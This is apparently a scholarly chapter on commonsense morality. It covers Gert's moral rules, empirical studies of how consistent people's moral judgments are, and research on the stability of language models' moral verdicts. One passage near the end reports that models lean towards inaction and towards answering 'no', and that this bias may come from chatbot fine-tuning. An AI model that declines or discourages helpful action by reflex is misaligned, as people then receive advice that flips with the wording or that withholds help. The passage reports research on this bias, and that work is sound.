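The American philosopher Bernard Gert thought that people already share a moral system, which they mostly use correctly without being able to state it, much as they use the grammar of their language. In *Common Morality* (2004), he took a middle course by setting out explicit rules and a procedure for making exceptions, without claiming that they would settle every dispute.

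Five of Gert's ten rules forbid causing harm directly: do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, do not deprive of pleasure. The other five forbid conduct that usually leads to harm: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, do your duty. By "duty" he meant only the tasks that come with a job or a role, such as a nurse's or a parent's. He called relieving other people's suffering a moral ideal rather than a rule. Morality encourages it but does not generally require it, though it can justify breaking a rule.

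Anyone who wants to break a rule has to pass a two-step test. The first step is to describe the act using only its morally relevant features, which Gert lists as questions. Which rule would the act break? What harms would it cause, avoid or prevent, and what benefits would it bring? What does the person affected want and believe? Does the agent have a special responsibility for that person, as parents do for their children? Would the act prevent or punish someone else's wrongdoing? Is there a better alternative? Is the agent breaking the rule intentionally, or only knowingly? Is it the kind of emergency nobody plans to be in? The list does not include anyone's name or the fact that I am the person who wants the exception.

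The second step is to compare a situation in which everybody knows that people may break the rule in cases of this kind with one in which everybody knows that they may not. If all informed, impartial and rational people would prefer the first situation, Gert calls the act strongly justified. If they would all prefer the second, it is unjustified. If they would disagree, it is weakly justified, and they may also disagree about whether to punish it.

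Suppose Ruth has promised to look after her neighbour Tom's dog for a weekend so that he can go walking with friends. On Friday night an ambulance takes her mother to a distant hospital with a suspected stroke. If Ruth's brother can take the dog, she should ask him. If nobody can, she is strongly justified in breaking her promise. She would spoil Tom's weekend, but she would do it to be with her mother in an emergency that neither of them could have planned for. And if everyone knew that people may break such promises in such emergencies, they would still trust one another's promises about as much as before, and they would be glad of the exception when their own mothers fell ill.

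If Ruth wants to go because someone has offered her a concert ticket, the answer changes. When everyone knows that people may break a promise as soon as something more enjoyable turns up, a promise is worth almost nothing. Ruth could pretend to be ill and Tom would never find out, but that doesn't help her. The test is about everyone knowing that people may do this kind of thing, even if nobody knows that Ruth did it. Sidgwick's idea that secrecy can make an act right fails this test.

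But suppose Ruth's mother is not ill, only recently widowed, and sounded very low on the phone. Some impartial people will think a miserable weekend for her mother is worse than a spoilt one for Tom, and others won't. They may also disagree about the effects of allowing the exception. One person expects people to use it honestly, while another expects them to lie about unhappy relatives. Gert accepted both kinds of disagreement as permanent features of morality, and he added two more. People interpret the rules differently, so Tom may think Ruth made a promise while Ruth thinks she only said she would try. They also disagree about whom the rules protect, including whether they protect the dog.

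Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, titled his chapter on Gert "A Common Morality for Hedgehogs", after the saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. The title fits because Gert puts every exception through the same test. Relying on one test also raises the question of whether Gert described what people do or supplied his own theory. Hardly anyone goes through his questions before telephoning a neighbour, but Levine's participants reasoned in a similar way about the new fishing hook, so at least part of the test seems familiar. Gert's procedure resembles Hooker's rule consequentialism, but Gert did not tell people to choose whichever rules produce the most good. He let rational people rank harms differently, so he had to leave some cases open.

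### How a practice finds its mistakes

Ruth's neighbours can argue about the third case because they agree about so much else. It is more troubling when everybody agrees and is wrong. People get their thick concepts, their paradigm cases and their ability to recognise reasons from their society, and so did children in slave-owning societies. If people can judge their society's moral practice only by its own standards, it is hard to see how they could discover that it is unjust.

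The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a related objection to Williams, which Cueni and Queloz report and answer in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?* (2021). She said Williams wrote as if doing away with theory would leave us with "people like Bernard Williams", who are thoughtful, self-critical and alert to distortions in their experience. She thought most people instead live by crude theories they have never examined, and that we need good theories to drive out the bad. She added that we need something to correct our selfishness and a way to state moral ideas in a form lawmakers can use.

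Williams thought that people expose a prejudice by looking more closely at it, and that very general principles are often no help. Suppose an employer who refuses to hire women says that he wants someone intelligent and reliable, then rejects an intelligent and reliable woman. He is being inconsistent, but he can remove the inconsistency, though not the injustice, by saying that he wants someone intelligent, reliable and male. It is better to ask him what he is trying to do. He is trying to get a job done well, and being male has nothing to do with that. More often he will offer some other reason, which he believes because it suits him, and his critics then have to examine that reason and show how he came to believe it.

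Baier's answer was that people can share the work of correcting customs. The encyclopedia entry *Baier, Annette (1929–)* describes her view that reflection belongs to a community of people with many different perspectives, who use sympathy as well as argument. They start from inherited customs, keep the ones that survive scrutiny and drop the rest. This is plausible as long as the people a custom hurts belong to the community and can make themselves heard, but slaves usually could not.

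Cueni and Queloz agree with Nussbaum about the needs but disagree about what it takes to meet them. The strength of the demand for explicit, consistent principles depends on who has to justify which decisions to whom. In a small village, people may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it. In a large modern society, they don't know the officials, so they need stated principles to check that the officials are being impartial. Even then, they don't need a complete theory. The US Supreme Court, for example, decides only the cases that come before it, tries not to settle more future cases than it must, and answers to the citizens of one country. Someone deciding how to treat a friend has less need of stated principles, and might lose something by insisting on them. Williams thought that people's lives lacked depth unless they "feel more than they can say".

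Having a theory does not guarantee that people will find the mistakes in their moral rules either. Sidgwick's theory, for example, did not lead him to reject the double standard about chastity.

Medicine is an example of a practice that did change. Beauchamp quotes the British physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that a patient loses his right to the truth if hearing it might kill him. The American Medical Association modelled its first code of ethics, in 1847, on Percival's book. A generation later, Sidgwick found that most people were still willing to lie to an invalid. Doctors had plenty of clear cases and a long tradition of kindness, but for well over a century neither led them to ask whether patients wanted to be deceived. Beauchamp says that traditional medical ethics neglected autonomy, patients' right to make their own decisions, and that doctors and philosophers gave it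 much more importance only in recent decades.

In research, Congress acted because people had read about what had happened to particular men and women in experiments. Their anger was enough for them to recognize that those experiments were wrong, but a hospital still needed a way to judge the next one, which would be different. The Commission therefore wrote down that researchers must obtain informed consent, a rule that a hospital could apply to experiments nobody had yet thought of. The hospital did not have to decide whether consent matters because it makes people happier or because they have a right to be asked.

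## How consistent are ordinary people's moral judgments?

A hospital committee that applies a written rule about consent still has to judge whether a particular patient understood what he was agreeing to. If its members would judge the same patient differently in March and in April, the rule guides their decisions less than it seems to. Sidgwick thought people often change their verdict on the same conduct after learning hardly anything new about it, but he relied only on his own observation. Psychologists have since measured how often this happens, and have tested whether a person's judgments about many different cases fit together well enough for one set of priorities to explain them all. Most people's judgments fit together surprisingly well when made within a quarter of an hour, but many people answer the same question differently a week later.

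### Weighing civilians against soldiers

Most experiments on moral dilemmas offer only two choices, such as pushing a man off a footbridge or letting five people die. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested what people do when they can also choose something in between. They described a war that country A is certain to win. A can fight country B's army with conventional weapons, bomb B's civilians until B surrenders, or do some of each. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb at all. If A kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, A saves about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

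The researchers wrote 21 scenarios that differed only in the numbers, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved per civilian killed. 1,745 adults in the United States went through the whole set twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

At least once, 71% of participants chose a middle option, and most of these people did so repeatedly. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They also took account of who had chosen to be involved. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. If *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, the formula is very nearly

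rightness = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, each further million saved on one side adds less than the million before, which favours compromise. The table gives the estimated weights and the option that the formula ranks highest when 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers are at risk.

| | Weight on civilians (α) | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
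|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Neither group chose the war | 0.61 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

These are averages, and individuals differed a good deal. About a fifth of the participants gave the same extreme answer throughout both rounds.

### A test of consistent weighing

The researchers tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to check whether one set of preferences could explain everything a shopper buys. If she buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same price, she apparently likes apples at least as much as pears. She contradicts herself if she later buys pears when apples are cheaper. The axiom also rules out contradictions that appear only across a chain of choices, such as preferring apples to pears,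 pears to plums and plums to apples.

Suppose a participant in the war study first faces the version described above, where the options satisfy *s* = 6 − 1.5*c*. He spares 1 million civilians and saves 4.5 million soldiers, which we can write as (1, 4.5). He could have chosen (2, 3), so he apparently finds (1, 4.5) at least as right. In the next scenario the options satisfy *s* = 9 − 3*c*, and he chooses (2, 3). This time he could have chosen (1, 6), which spares as many civilians as (1, 4.5) and saves 1.5 million more soldiers. Since he chose (2, 3) over an option better than (1, 4.5), he must find (2, 3) more right than (1, 4.5), which contradicts his first choice. The choices also look odd without the algebra, because he sacrificed 3 million civilians when each death saved one and a half soldiers, but only 1 million when each death saved three.

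A person who answers the 21 scenarios at random typically violates the axiom 61 times, out of a possible 152. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but whose answers were independent of one another, typically violated it 45 times. The median for real participants was zero. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had chosen the war, 71% of participants never violated the axiom. The figure was 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered.

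Someone who always spares every civilian can't violate the axiom, so the people who compromised are a better test of consistency. Between 58% and 64% of them, depending on the round, never violated it, and about 90% violated it seven times or fewer.

These results bear on the dispute between Sidgwick, who thought people needed a higher principle to decide between conflicting duties, and Ross, who was content with a considered opinion. Most participants weighed lives against lives in an orderly way without being given a principle. But the axiom only tests whether a person's weights stay the same. Someone who cares far more about soldiers than civilians can pass, as can someone with the opposite priorities. Individuals may therefore have quite definite weights even if their shared morality doesn't provide any.

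### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against a theory proposed by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene had proposed that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while people use conscious reasoning to add up the lives. He and Fiery Cushman suggested that people can't trade this alarm off against anything else. If so, people would sometimes spare all the civilians and sometimes save all the soldiers, but a compromise would never feel right to them.

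Greene objected that his theory does not deny that people can compromise, and he pointed to later work in which he and a colleague described people combining emotion with calculation. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had not disputed their main finding, that people's compromises are consistent with one another. They argued that his theory would need a process that picks the best available option every time, beyond some combination of emotion and calculation, because people who merely respond to the numbers commit dozens of violations of consistency.

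This is a fair reply to Greene, but the researchers seem to overstate their case when they also claim that conscious reasoning could not produce consistent compromises because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. Someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers satisfies the axiom, apart from rounding effects, without having to remember anything. Participants in general didn't follow exactly this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when the exchange was more favourable, but some may have used other simple rules. Their judgments were orderly whether or not they used such rules, and that order is what matters for whether people can weigh duties without a theory.

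### The same question a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 participants, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save several people by causing one death. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). Six to eight days later they rated all six again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognize.

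The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, so that "should" became "should not" or the reverse. The ratings that crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the scale, so most of these reversals were not just small shifts around the midpoint. Still, 46% of participants never reversed a judgment, and most of the others reversed only one or two.

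Participants' judgments were much less stable for some dilemmas than for others. Only 8% reversed their judgment of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, while 20% reversed their judgment of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) sets out the chemical plant dilemma in full.

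People can change their minds for good reasons without being inconsistent, so the researchers asked the same people a third time, about a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. Someone who has found a good argument should usually stick to the new judgment, but participants who had reversed a judgment between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again, with odds about five times as high. Only 16% said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with someone, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their judgments.

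The changes may still have had reasons behind them, because people often don't know why they changed their minds. Some of the changes may also be measurement errors. People may answer an online survey about an unlikely dilemma more casually than they would decide a real one, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think the instability is a problem for philosophers such as Ross, who called considered moral judgments the data of ethics. If I say on Monday that the visitor should divert the gas and a week later that she should not, one of my judgments is wrong. Unless I have an independent way to tell which, I have little reason to trust either. This seems right about the gas case, but it gives less reason to doubt the judgment about the surgeon, which most people repeated. Ross could also reply that he never claimed certainty about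 what to do in a particular case, only about general duties such as gratitude and keeping promises.

Rehren also collected results from questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with general statements such as "You have an obligation to help those who have helped you". In one study, people answered twice, a month apart. The correlation between their answers was 0.87 for statements about family, 0.71 for reciprocity and 0.66 for fairness. In another, 14% of answers about fairness crossed the midpoint of the scale over a year. That is about the same as the figure for the dilemmas, but over a much longer period, which gives people more opportunity to change their minds for good reasons.

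These statements are also more controversial than Ross's duties. One fairness item says it is morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone can change their mind about inheritance without doubting that fairness matters.

### Order and wording

When people change a judgment without good reason, they may be influenced by things like the previous question or how someone describes the case, which experimenters can vary on purpose. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) did so in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to switch the boxcar onto a side track, where it would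 kill one person. The other was to push a man into its path or drop him there through a trapdoor.

People who judged the switch first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. People who judged it after one of the other cases gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The order hardly changed the rating for pushing, which was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it affected specialists in ethics no less than other philosophers. The researchers told half the participants to reflect and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effect.

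Some of these participants may have been trying to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and so judge it more harshly. When pushing came first, 45% of people gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 24% when the switch came first. Comparing cases in this way is reasonable, and casuists recommend it, but the result shouldn't depend on which case a person reads first.

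The effect of wording is harder to justify. In another of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's cases, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. The first programme can equally be described as one under which 600 people will die. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would be saved, but 79% chose it when they read how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

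One defence is that people may understand "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that this reading should have affected the second case people saw as much as the first. Instead, answers to the second case moved towards those that the wording of the first had encouraged.

Comparing two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers if the wording changed. Suppose 40% of one group approve of an act under one description, and 60% of another group approve of it under a different one. If everyone had seen both descriptions, as few as 20% might have changed their answers, or everyone might have, with 40% switching from approval to disapproval and 60% switching the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people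 with both wordings, for four kinds of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

People's moral judgments can also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals* reports six experiments in which participants considered killing one person directly to save many others, and killing one person indirectly to save a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. Perhaps people who see only one act pay attention to how the victim dies, and notice the number of people saved only when they have another number to compare it with. Either consideration could be a good reason, but how much importance people gave each one depended on whether they judged the acts separately or together.

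Landy (2023) tested 134 students in the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. The students made different judgments when they chose between acts or rated them than when they did a matching task, in which people usually supply the value that would make two options equally good. Landy concluded that people sometimes construct their moral judgments "on the fly".

### Who should get the kidney?

Some researchers collect people's moral judgments to train AI systems to follow them, and they usually ask only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether once is enough. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people who chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details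 in a different order.

When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, people were also very consistent, choosing the same patient at least 99% of the time. In one such pair, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited seven years for a kidney and the other only one. People were less consistent about pairs that divided them. In one of these, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents. Participants split 53% to 47% between these two, and on average each participant made their usual choice 86% of the time.

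The other 14% of choices went the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study found the same percentage of reversals, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone chooses patient A on eight days out of ten. Only 20% of the choices go against the usual one, but there is a 36% chance that the answers on two of the days, picked at random, differ. Reversals between two sessions are closer to a flip rate, the share of cases in which a verdict changes although nothing morally relevant has changed. Researchers also use flip rates to assess language models.

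Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which suggests that they found the decision difficult rather than that they were inattentive. Some may have been indifferent. If two duties can be exactly equal, as Ross allowed, a person who is indifferent between two patients doesn't contradict himself by choosing different patients on different days. But the researchers point out that the patients themselves care which of them is chosen.

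People's answers are least stable in close cases, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to model a person's moral views. Close cases are needed to learn, for example, how much someone thinks a dependent matters compared with years of waiting. The researchers built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Part of the disagreement came from the method, because even models of a perfectly consistent artificial decision-maker agreed only 89% of the time.

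Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers then trained several kinds of model to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose judgments changed most than for those whose judgments changed least, depending on the kind of model.

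They also found that people who took more of the patients' features into account were less stable, which makes consistency look less impressive. Someone who looks only at years on the waiting list will always give the same answer, just as someone who always spares every civilian can't violate the axiom in the war study. Systematization would probably also make people more consistent by giving them fewer things to weigh, but that is an improvement only if the things they stop weighing don't matter.

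Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier choices, or that they may have been working out what they really cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is correct, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

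### How both results can be true

A person can weigh moral considerations consistently on any one day but weigh them differently a week later. The two choices that violated the axiom illustrate this. Under the formula fitted to the war study, (1, 4.5) is the best option in the first scenario for someone who gives civilians a third of the weight. In the second scenario, (2, 3) is the best option for someone who gives them six-sevenths. Someone whose weights changed this way within a week could answer all 21 scenarios both times without a violation, and his answers would contradict each other only if we combined the two sets.

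Guzmán and colleagues think that people construct their weights for each situation and then discard them. Among the participants who changed their answers when the civilians or soldiers became willing, 49% had no violations in either round. Those people had a good reason to change their weights. But if people construct their weights each time, other things might affect them too, such as tiredness or the case they have just read. The researchers did not retest participants a week later, so we don't know how much their weights would have changed. They also always listed the options as numbers of deaths. People might have chosen differently if they had read how many would live, given what happened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed "saved" to "die".

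The evidence therefore gives some support to Ross's view that people can weigh duties sensibly without a formula. At least in difficult cases, it also gives some support to Sidgwick's view that the same person's verdicts vary without good reason.

### Promises, honesty and fairness

Hardly any of this research is about the rules people use every day. The participants judged bombing campaigns, runaway boxcars and the allocation of kidneys, which are decisions few of them will ever face. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that their results may not apply to honesty and fairness, to dealings with family and friends, or to harms less serious than death. The experiments on cutting in line and the new fishing hook involved more familiar situations, but they tested what people's judgments depend on, not whether people would repeat them a week later.

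If everyday cases are like the kidney cases, we should expect people to be very consistent about most promises. Whether to return a book on Friday, as promised, is as clear as a choice between patients who differ only in ways that favour one of them. Malory's choice between Chris's shopping and Sam's burst pipes is more like the pairs that divided people, so Malory might well decide differently on another day. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both cases several times over a few weeks and varying how badly Chris needs the food or how fast Sam's kitchen is flooding.

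Even that would leave out the effect of self-interest. The people in these experiments had nothing to gain from their answers, but someone deciding whether to keep a promise often has. If Malory hates shopping, the leak may seem more urgent than it would to somebody else.

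## How consistently do language models apply commonsense morality?

A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, has no personal inconvenience to avoid when it judges a moral case. Researchers can also give it the same case hundreds of times, starting afresh and changing one word each time. They have collected more than two million moral verdicts from models this way. How consistent the models look depends a great deal on what the researchers changed.

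### From labelled verdicts to general-purpose models

Early attempts to give computers a commonsense morality relied on labels. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset with their paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It consists of short scenarios with moral labels from online workers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) explains that the dataset's five parts cover justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

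Liwei Jiang and colleagues used some of this fifth part to train Delphi, a model that answered moral questions. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they describe a training set of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, all from crowdworkers. Users could ask Delphi open or yes/no questions, or have it compare two actions.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a system like Delphi could only mimic the people who had labelled its data. Sidgwick would have shared this complaint, because he wanted to know what people ought to think. But a system that mimics its labellers well could still be useful to someone who only wants to know what commonsense morality holds, if the labellers are typical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of Delphi's labellers were educated people living in the United States, so most were not typical.

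General-purpose chatbots have since replaced these specialized systems. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour using methods such as feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, and rewards for answers that a program can check (Madur 2026, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*). Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside 14 models for concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that models form these concepts during the first stage and that later training selectively alters them. So today's models seem to get much of their morality from ordinary writing rather than from a list of approved verdicts.

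### Three reasons why a verdict can change

Suppose someone asks a model twice whether Malory may leave Chris without groceries to help Sam with the burst pipes, and it answers yes the first time and no the second. If the two questions were identical, the difference is random variation, because chatbots usually pick each word partly by chance.

If Tuesday's question listed the two options in the opposite order, the model may be sensitive to irrelevant wording. But if Monday's version said that Sam "begged for help" and Tuesday's said that Sam "mentioned a leak", the words imply different facts about how bad the leak is, and a sensible friend would take them into account.

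A flip rate should not count justified changes of answer like this one, so researchers have to decide which differences are morally irrelevant before they can measure it. Some of their decisions are debatable.

### The same quarrel retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models either said who was at fault (the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one) or gave no verdict. The researchers then had another model rewrite each post in several ways, and collected 129,156 judgments of the new versions. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

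Some rewrites were trivial, such as those that changed the weather or added an irrelevant sentence. Others changed the viewpoint, either to a more neutral first-person account or to a story about "the main person". The table compares how often these changes flipped a verdict with how often a model's verdicts on the original post differed across three runs.

| | Three identical runs disagreed | Trivial edit flipped verdict | New viewpoint flipped verdict |
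|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had little effect beyond random variation. This seems right for DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after a trivial edit nearly twice as often as it gave differing answers to the same post. The comparison also understates the effect of edits, because a post counts as inconsistent if any one of three answers differs, while a verdict counts as changed only if one particular answer differs from the model's usual verdict. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small effect.

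The new viewpoint had a larger effect, but it is harder to say whether the models' response to it was a mistake. The rewrites also removed the forum's jargon, which may explain some of the flips. And a viewpoint can carry information. Readers have more reason to believe that a man's brother kept interrupting him if an outside narrator reports it than if the man does, because the brother might tell it differently. The models' verdicts also moved in a consistent direction, from blaming one person towards blaming both or neither. To find out whether this is a mistake, researchers would need to show people the same pairs of stories.

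One man's post said that his girlfriend often became very anxious after drinking caffeine, and that he had tried to nudge her out of having a cup of tea. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, although he had done the same thing in both versions. But a reader might reasonably think that a man with no doubts is more likely to be overbearing, so it isn't obvious that the verdict should have stayed the same.

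Verdicts flipped most often in ambiguous cases. Rewriting a post was roughly twice as likely to flip a model's verdict when the model's answers to the original post varied a lot from one run to the next. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were also much less stable than those that blamed the other party. People choosing between kidney patients showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also kept the stories the same and varied how they asked for a verdict. They asked for it before the explanation, asked for it after the explanation, or moved the instructions into the system message, which a developer writes to govern the whole conversation. The verdicts matched across these formats only 67.6% of the time.

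Having to explain a judgment first might give a model or a person a good reason to change it. Moving the same instructions to another place gives no such reason, yet it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the original stories. GPT-4.1 had been the steadiest of the four models when nothing changed. However, the 67.6% figure probably understates how consistent the models would be on typical posts. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, but verdicts blaming the other party, the most stable kind, made up more than half of the full collection.

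Many people who consult a chatbot just tell it their story. When the researchers gave models only the story, without asking for a verdict in a set form, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models often gave sympathy and practical advice instead, and about a fifth of the answers contained no verdict. Someone who wants to know whether they behaved badly may have to ask directly.

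### Yes, no and the order of the options

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" whether the question was about doing something or not doing it, so they could recommend opposite courses of action depending on the wording.

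Reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the answers of the four models in the study by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Cheung and colleagues found some evidence that both biases arise when developers fine-tune a model to be a chatbot.

A preference for doing nothing can be consistent, since many people think that killing is worse than letting die. But the models showed it even when acting would harm no one. They chose to help other people 99.25% of the time when helping meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a disliked but useful job, but only about half the time when it required a change. People chose to help about half the time in both situations.

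Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether newer models still had such problems, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The ten models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Huang's method separates what a model favours from its tendency to give a certain kind of answer. Let *p* be the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an act, and *q* the probability that it answers "no" when asked whether it opposes the act. Both answers favour the act, so a consistent model should have *p* = *q*. Huang calculates

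stance = *p* + *q* − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p* − *q*

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.9. The model would seem to be against the act if asked only the first question, and strongly in favour if asked only the second. Together, the answers show a slightly favourable stance of 0.2 and a pull of −0.6, which is a strong tendency to say "no".

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91, close to the largest possible. Most of this came from the word "no", and the rest from a tendency to choose the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on the ordinary yes/no test. But when Huang used neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Huang tested the ten models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, and every configuration showed at least one such bias.

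Huang also found that the models' stances were much steadier than their yes/no answers. When models rated the acts using 24 combinations of wording and scale, the estimates of each stance typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a range from −1 to 1. Their free-text decisions largely agreed with these ratings. Many apparent changes of moral judgment are therefore changes in how a model responds to the answer format, but someone who relies on a single yes/no answer can still get the wrong advice.

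### Can one ranking explain a model's choices?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether one set of priorities could explain all the choices language models made, much as the war study did with people. They showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. A ranking can explain the answers only if they contain no cycles, such as judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

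Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers to all the pairs fit a single ranking. The model gave those answers at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets.

The answers fit a ranking in 36 sets, far more than chance would produce. Each set compared seven kinds of wrong in 21 pairs, and random answers to 21 pairs would fit a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But if the pairs always list the wrongs in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will also produce a perfect ranking, and will reverse it when the order changes. Grok did something close to this in one set, ranking physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order but sixth when the researchers reversed it. Across all five models, reversing the order changed the ranking,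 or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They call these rankings an artifact because, for the models they checked, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Huang, by contrast, averages over different forms of a question to find a model's real stance.

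They disagree less than it may seem. Averaging a model's answers about the same pair of wrongs over both orders fairly cancels a preference for the first option. Averaging its answers about minor wrongs with those about serious ones is less fair, because a model might properly rank them differently. Both averages describe a model's general tendency, but a person asking for advice usually gets one answer.

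### What it means for models to disagree

Disagreement between models is different from inconsistency within one model. Madur gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first with reasoning off and then with it on. With reasoning off, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios.

Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often judges disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

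α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

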